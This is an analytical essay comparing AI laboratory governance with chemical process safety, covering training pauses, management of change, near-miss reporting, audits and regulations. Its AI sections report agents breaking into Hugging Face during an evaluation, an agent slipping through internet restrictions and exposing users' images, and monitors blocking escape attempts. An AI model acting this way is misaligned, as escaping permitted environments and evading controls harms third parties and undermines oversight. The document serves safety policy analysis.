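A trained model on a disk is safer than a hot reactor in one respect, because it does nothing until someone runs it. If the laboratory ends every job, the model doesn't improve by itself. But people can copy, steal or restart it, and agents that still hold passwords can keep working elsewhere. OpenAI's listed precautions for GPT-6 Astra include encrypting checkpoints (the saved copies of a model in training) and isolating the machines more strictly.

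The surroundings of the laboratory continue to change, like the reactor wall at Seveso. On the earlier estimate, the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better algorithms multiply the value of each chip by about 3.5 a year. If a laboratory stopped training for six months but kept buying chips and collecting ideas at those rates, its next training run could use

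√(3.3 × 3.5) = 3.4

times the effective compute of the last one. If software progress ran at twice the old pace, the figure would be 6.4. Without the pause, the laboratory would probably have trained a model or two in between and learned from each. So a pause in training alone can produce a larger and less familiar step when it ends. As with lifting a cap on compute, the laboratory would need to go in small steps, here by training several smaller models in turn.

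Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed is equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. During a pause, the company could use its chips to serve customers, do safety research or run more experiments, but only the experiments would build up ideas for the next model.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much the value of a pause depends on what is done during it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. It changed the conditions before restarting, as a chemical plant should. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory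 slowing a model because of its hacking ability, and noted that OpenAI still planned to release it.

In September OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch, says that the pause followed several more incidents. In one, an agent on a search task got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Suspending evaluations made sense, since the Hugging Face attack had begun during one. But a laboratory also uses evaluations to learn what its models can do, so a long suspension would leave it with less information about them, a little like turning off a reactor's thermometer along with its stirrer.

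### Proposals for pacing

Most current proposals aim to slow development rather than end it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do regardless of what other companies decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

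On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific limit based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which it calls the loss. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

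Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal that developers should not cross a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

This comes closer to a safe operating limit than anything Anthropic has adopted, because it ties a stop to a measured value and sets a condition for restarting. But it may take effect too late. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), another Chinese report, puts OpenAI's best internal model at 0.73. The loss had fallen by at most 0.10 between GPT-3.5 and the end of 2025, so it fell by at least 0.16 in the following 11 months. At that rate, the model after next could reach 0.70 in about two months.

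Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, followed on 30 November by calling for a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grows. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier. Some insiders told Mills that companies should go further and stop training new models entirely.

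### Objections and replies

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the uncertainty about each fragment. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 fragments with a loss of 0.76 each, and an equally good model divides it into 130. The second model's loss per fragment is 76/130, or 0.58, so it would seem far past the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The companies also measure on their own private code, so they would need a shared set of texts that no model had seen in training. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, and a limit would probably need a second measure of what models can do after all their training.

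A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic has argued, in a passage quoted by Downes (2026), that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing wider deliberation. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep the same standards.

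The longer a leading developer pauses, the more of its lead it loses. The best open models were about four months behind in May 2026. Against them, a two-week pause uses up about an eighth of the lead. A six-week pause, which is how long Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model, uses up about a third. A leader can therefore pause briefly and stay ahead of the open models. But its lead over its closest rival may be only a few weeks, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic would gain most from an agreement with each other. They were still far from one in August, when Axios reported that OpenAI paused some work only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue.

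Rivals abroad pose a larger problem, since nobody has yet shown how to verify that every country has stopped. If the leaders stopped, Chinese and open-model companies would soon catch up, but they would then have no stronger models to learn from and would have to find the next improvements themselves, with fewer chips. That would give the leaders some more time, though the followers could shorten it by buying more chips during the pause.

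The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more hopeful. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until shared safety standards exist, and that he signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI.

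An older objection is that people wouldn't know what to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them would have taught little about dangerous systems. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes even one or two more years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but the laboratory would need to keep enough compute for safety experiments, and a uniform cut of 79% would not leave enough.

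Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing quickly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki writes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument counts most against stopping all training, because attackers might then get better models than defenders have. It counts much less against stopping the use of AI in AI research, because a laboratory could still keep using its best trusted models to find and fix security flaws.

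## Controlling changes, reporting near misses and admitting inspectors

An engineer sizes a vent or sets a trip for one recipe in one vessel. If the recipe or vessel later changes, these safeguards may become inadequate, although they look the same. Chemical companies therefore review changes before making them and investigate small failures in case an earlier review missed something. Governments send inspectors, partly because companies neglect both tasks.

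### What counts as a change

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires hazardous plants to have a procedure called management of change. It covers any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, except a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn pump for one of the same specification. Before making a change, the company must record its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last, which instructions need revising and who must approve it. It must also train affected staff before the process restarts.

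Typically, a chemist checks the reaction data, a process engineer checks the cooling and the vent, and an instrument engineer checks the alarms and trips. They repeat any tests whose results the change could affect. Solvent from a new supplier may need only a screening test for impurities, but a larger vessel needs a new heat balance. Temporary changes need an end date, because an alarm bypass easily becomes permanent.

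A process can also change without anyone altering the equipment. The CSB's safety bulletin *Management of Change* describes a refinery that lost its electricity in 1998 and took 12 hours to get its steam back. By then, tarry oil had begun to solidify in the pipe to a partly filled drum, so operators could not inject steam by the normal route to cool the contents. About a day and a half after the power failure, a crew opened the drum, believing it had cooled. The middle was still hot, and the oil that poured out caught fire, killing six people.

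### Yellow 96 in Paterson

Morton International made a fuel dye called Yellow 96 in Paterson, New Jersey, by heating two chemicals together. The reaction gives off heat, and from about 195 °C the dye decomposes and gives off more. The CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* describes how the company lost control of this process through changes that nobody reviewed properly.

Morton's researchers in Hounslow, England, knew about both reactions by 1989. They recommended tests of the worst case, several alarms and an emergency shutdown, and their memo reached Paterson by fax. But the information package that Paterson's engineers used to design the process did not include the decomposition.

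The researchers had wanted one of the reactants added in four equal portions, according to the CSB's *Morton International Explosion*. In 1990 the managers in Paterson decided instead to load everything at the start and heat it in stages. This reduced workers' exposure to a toxic ingredient, but it also meant all the reactant was in the vessel, unreacted, when the heating began.

In 1996 Morton moved production from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels and made the batches about 9% larger. Both changes fell under its own management-of-change procedure, but nobody used it. Staff crossed out the old quantities on the instruction sheet and wrote in the new ones, but left the old vessel size. The CSB later calculated that the mixture had about 10% less cooled wall per gallon than before. Removing the same heat from each gallon would require an 11% larger temperature difference between the mixture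 and the coolant. An engineer could have worked this out from the drawings before the first large batch.

The process had already overheated several times.

| Batch | Vessel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (1991) | 1,000 gallons | reached 134 °C in a step meant to end at 110 °C |
| 5 (1991) | 1,000 gallons | reached 120 °C in a step meant to stay at or below 110 °C |
| 14 and 15 (1994) | 1,000 gallons | above 150 °C for about 30 minutes |
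| 18 (1995) | 1,000 gallons | above 150 °C for 75 minutes |
| 28 (April 1997) | 2,000 gallons | heated much faster than expected; operators noted "cooling water of no use" |
| 30 (October 1997) | 2,000 gallons | above 150 °C for about 30 minutes |
| 31 (March 1998) | 2,000 gallons | above 150 °C for about 45 minutes; operators later put the peak at 180 to 200 °C |
| 32 (8 April 1998) | 2,000 gallons | exploded |

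The temperature chart ended at 150 °C, the normal temperature of the final step, so it showed how long a batch had been too hot but not its peak temperature. Operators regained control each time and often didn't mention the overheating. Supervisors who did know thought of high temperatures as a quality problem, and the only warning on the instruction sheet was that yield and quality would suffer above 160 °C. A review team in 1995 wrote "Not Applicable" when it considered what would happen in a runaway reaction.

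Five of the 25 batches made before the 1996 changes overheated, as did three of the six made afterwards. The increase could have been chance. If the eight hot batches had been scattered at random among the 31, at least three would have fallen in the last six about 16% of the time. The production record alone was therefore not enough to prove that the larger vessel was worse. The calculation of wall area could have shown it, and the hot batches of 1991 were reason enough to investigate.

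For batch 32, the operators left the steam on for 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 1 to 5 for other operators, and turned on the cooling water at a temperature about 30 °C higher than others did. The explosion blew the hatch off the vessel and injured nine workers. The vessel's bursting disc had an opening of 28 square inches, and Morton later calculated that it needed 116. T2 had seen similar warning signs in its early batches, and it too kept adjusting its recipe without finding the cause.

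### A new AI model as a change

Leading AI laboratories use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. Bodkin and colleagues give Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and point out that rules tied to public deployment don't address the risks of this internal use. OpenAI requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it, which is in effect a change review. A full procedure would also cover changes that don't involve a new model.

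| Change at the laboratory | Chemical counterpart | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model joins the research | a new ingredient | behaviour and research ability, in a small isolated trial |
| Many more copies of the same model | a larger batch | how much of the work people still check, and whether the tool for stopping jobs still reaches all of them |
| New tools or passwords for agents | a new pipe between two vessels | whether the agents can leave their permitted environment |
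| A new monitoring model | a new thermometer | old and new monitors on the same records |
| No human approval for some step | removal of an interlock | how many planted errors get through |

Changes that look small separately can add up, as they did in Paterson. Suppose a new model works 1.5 times as fast as the old one, and the laboratory also runs 1.5 times as many copies. The AI then does 2.25 times as much work, so if the staff check the same amount as before, the share they check falls to 44% of its earlier level. The amount of checking per unit of AI work corresponds to cooled wall per gallon, and the laboratory can calculate it before making the change.

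Replacement in kind is harder to define for AI. An identical copy of a model, with the same permissions on the same type of machine, would qualify. A model retrained on slightly different data probably should not qualify, because its behaviour may have changed in ways nobody has tested.

A laboratory that changes something every day can't hold a full review each time. Chemical plants have the same problem on a smaller scale, so they sort changes by what could go wrong. A laboratory could use a short checklist for most changes and keep independent review for those that affect how much AI does unsupervised or how people would stop it. The reviewer should not be someone whose project is waiting for the new model. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland and others propose a mandatory delay before any new model may be used for AI research. The delay would allow time for a review, which someone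 would still have to carry out.

### Near misses and leading indicators

Morton's hot batches were near misses, events that could have caused an accident but didn't. If an incident caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, OSHA's rules require a covered plant to begin investigating within 48 hours.

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a plant is becoming safer, so companies also count smaller events. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for this, API RP 754, sorts them into four tiers. The last column of the table lists possible AI counterparts.

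| Tier | At a chemical plant | At an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large leak, or one that seriously hurts someone | agents break into another company's computers |
| 2 | a smaller leak | an agent leaves its permitted environment but does little harm |
| 3 | the process passes a safe operating limit, or a safety system has to act | a monitor blocks an escape attempt |
| 4 | overdue repairs, training or change reviews | overdue shutdown drills, or alerts that nobody has investigated |

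Companies use common definitions for Tiers 1 and 2, so outsiders can compare one company with another. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a plant's own use, because plants differ too much in what they count. Tier 4 contains the leading indicators, which show, before anything has leaked, that people are neglecting the safeguards. Morton's hot batches would have belonged in Tier 3 and its missing change review in Tier 4.

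Counting smaller events also makes it easier to tell a real change from chance. A rise from four serious AI incidents a month to eight could easily be random. If a laboratory also counts blocked attempts and these rise from 40 a month to 80, the difference is more than three and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. A higher count may still mean only that people are reporting more. If managers reward low counts, the counts will fall whether or not the work becomes safer.

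*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes retrospectives alongside its count of subversion incidents. A laboratory would examine errors that its checks missed, and work out who or what should have caught them and how long they took to find. The monitoring alert at OpenAI two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face would be an obvious case to study.

They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets, but they could hide a laboratory that is getting worse while the others improve. It would be better to give the government each company's figures and publish the totals.

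### Hazards outside the list

The Morton explosion prompted a two-year federal study of reactive chemicals, according to the CSB's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*. The resulting report, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), found 167 serious accidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, which killed 108 people. About 35% were runaway reactions, and over half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) safety rules covered.

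Both agencies' rules rely on lists of hazardous chemicals. OSHA's list has 137, including 38 listed because they are highly reactive. OSHA chose those 38 from chemicals rated 3 or 4 on a fire-safety scale that runs from 0 to 4. Morton had rated Yellow 96 at 0, and the CSB thinks 1 was correct, so even an accurate rating would have left it off the list. Only a tenth of the accidents in the study involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

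Better ratings would not solve the problem, because how dangerously a chemical reacts also depends on the temperature, the quantity and what else is in the vessel. The sugar that exploded at a Louisville plant in 2024 is harmless in a kitchen. Part of the plant was once covered by the EPA's rule because it stored ammonia. In 2007 the company reduced its ammonia below the threshold, and the rule no longer applied, although the reactors continued to heat sugar.

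In its 2026 report on Louisville, the CSB therefore repeated its 2002 recommendation that regulators cover processes by criteria such as the heat a reaction releases, past accidents or the potential for catastrophe. Neither agency has done so. Since 2002 the CSB has investigated 15 more accidents involving reactive chemicals that the rules don't cover, and those accidents killed 31 people. The Louisville explosion caused about $40 million in damage, and Kentucky fined the plant $7,000 under a general duty to keep workers safe.

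An advantage of lists is that a small company can look up whether a rule applies to it, whereas a criterion based on heat requires a test and someone who can interpret it. When the EPA drew up its list in the 1990s, it said it lacked the technical information to define reactive substances. But the 2002 study found that over 90% of the accidents involved hazards already described in public literature, so requiring companies to search that literature would have been a reasonable start.

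A different approach puts the burden of proof on the company. The EPA's rule and the European directive of the time both excused a plant from some duties if the company could document that even a reasonable worst case would not be catastrophic. A company that wanted the exemption therefore had to study its worst case.

### The Chemical Safety Board's powers and prospects

Congress created the CSB in 1990 and modeled it on the board that investigates air crashes. CSB investigators can enter a site and subpoena records and witnesses, but the CSB can't fine anyone or order changes. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, explains in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* that OSHA and the EPA mostly look for broken rules. The CSB can also examine causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or poor maintenance. By law,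 nobody may use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which probably makes companies more willing to talk to it.

Companies, trade associations and states have adopted many of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's more than 1,000 recommendations. But OSHA and the EPA have not adopted its main recommendation on reactive chemicals in 24 years, which shows how little an investigator can do when a regulator is unwilling to act.

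The board's future is uncertain. It should have five members but has had two since July 2025. If one left, the other could approve the budget but not investigation reports or recommendations, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026). Both terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*.

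The White House has again proposed closing the agency, arguing that it duplicates the work of others. Congress has refused each time and gave it $14 million for the 2026 fiscal year. ArcaMax reports that a House committee's proposal for 2027 would cut the agency's budget but keep it open. The government is running on a stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). The law expires on 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

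In February 2026, the EPA also proposed loosening its accident rule. The proposal would change the provisions on third-party audits, power loss and natural hazards, among others, according to the abstract of the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In August, Spencer Fane expected a final version before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

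### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering the internal use of AI. As enacted, it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must publish a report on each new model before releasing it.

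Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition leaves out many near misses. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. One category that doesn't require injury or death covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

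The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would count under this definition only if it met every part of the last category, and lawyers could dispute each part. An OSHA investigator would ask a simpler question, whether the event could reasonably have led to a catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of the company's systems) within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. They must also give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model by the time they put it on the market. The Act largely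 exempts research and development before that point, and a model kept for AI research would never be put on the market.

### Release, computing power and lists

Each of these rules needs a trigger, and each trigger misses something.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA and EPA chemical rules | a listed or flammable substance above a set quantity | danger that comes from the process, as with Yellow 96 and sugar |
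| SB 53 | training compute; release, for the report on each model | changes in how the laboratory uses a model it already has |
| EU AI Act and code | training compute; sale or supply in the EU | a model used only for research inside the company |
| US executive order of June 2026 | a planned release | a model with no planned release |

Compliance with the executive order is also voluntary. The order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to a model 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In earlier drafts, the period was 90 days.

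A threshold for training compute works like a chemical list. It is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how the model is used. The same model poses a small risk when one researcher uses it to tidy code, but a much larger one when thousands of copies design the next model with little supervision.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. If better algorithms make each operation 3.5 times as effective every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. The leaders' newest models will stay above both thresholds, so this matters mainly for companies that follow the leaders and for small models that a leader trains specially for research.

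A rule could instead apply when AI does more than a set share of a company's AI research with little supervision, which would be like regulating a reaction by its heat. It would cover internal use directly, but a company could lower that share by reclassifying its work, so the rule would need an inspector who can see the records.

### Outside auditors and bills in Congress

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows what standard the auditors will apply.

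The accord is voluntary. In its Louisville report, the CSB quotes its former chair, Carolyn Merritt, as saying that "the problem with voluntary programs is not everyone volunteers". All the leading American laboratories have joined this accord, but any of them could withdraw.

How much an audit reveals depends on its scope. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Bodkin and colleagues explain that this standard checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. Another voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for outside evaluators but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. The most demanding proposal Bodkin and colleagues found, by Brundage and others, has four levels. From the second up, auditors would spend months inside the company,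 study its safety and security processes, and interview staff. An audit that checked only whether processes exist would have passed Morton, which had a management-of-change procedure but didn't use it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three stronger proposals that Congress was considering in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so it would still depend on release as a trigger.

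The SAFE AI Act, which is only a draft, would involve the government most closely in AI research. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. No chemical regulator has quite this power, though a limit on a reactor's feed rate has the same purpose. The government would need a faster measure of capability than today's indexes, which can take eight months to show that the pace of progress has doubled. Evaluators inside the company could help by watching how the research is done. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and if the pace had doubled, that period would bring as much progress as three years did before.

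### What an inspector may publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best guide to what such inspectors could tell the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers its report both with and without redactions, so they could compare what they knew with what the public would see.

In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of another report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. METR (2026) wrote two versions of its review, with an appendix on how they differed, and discussed Anthropic's redactions to the public version of the report. Readers could at least learn that someone outside the company had examined the redacted material.

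The terms were weaker for Anthropic's February report on automated research. The report had no marked redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which the public could see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* indicates where its conclusions rest on such evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

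Under these terms, METR still published its objections to the staff survey, including the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. An inspector can therefore explain why a company's argument is weak without releasing the data. But the public can't check the inspector's reasoning, which became a more serious problem with the heavily redacted November assessment.

Chemical investigators seldom have this difficulty, because publishing how a sugar reactor burst helps other companies avoid the same accident. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing how a laboratory doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, but that doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a government office that can protect it. The accord could require auditors to send such an office their full report and to state publicly what kind of evidence they left out of the public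 version and whether it would change a reader's conclusion.

METR also works by invitation, so Anthropic need not invite it back after a critical review. A chemical company can't keep the CSB out after an explosion, even if it objected to the CSB's last report.
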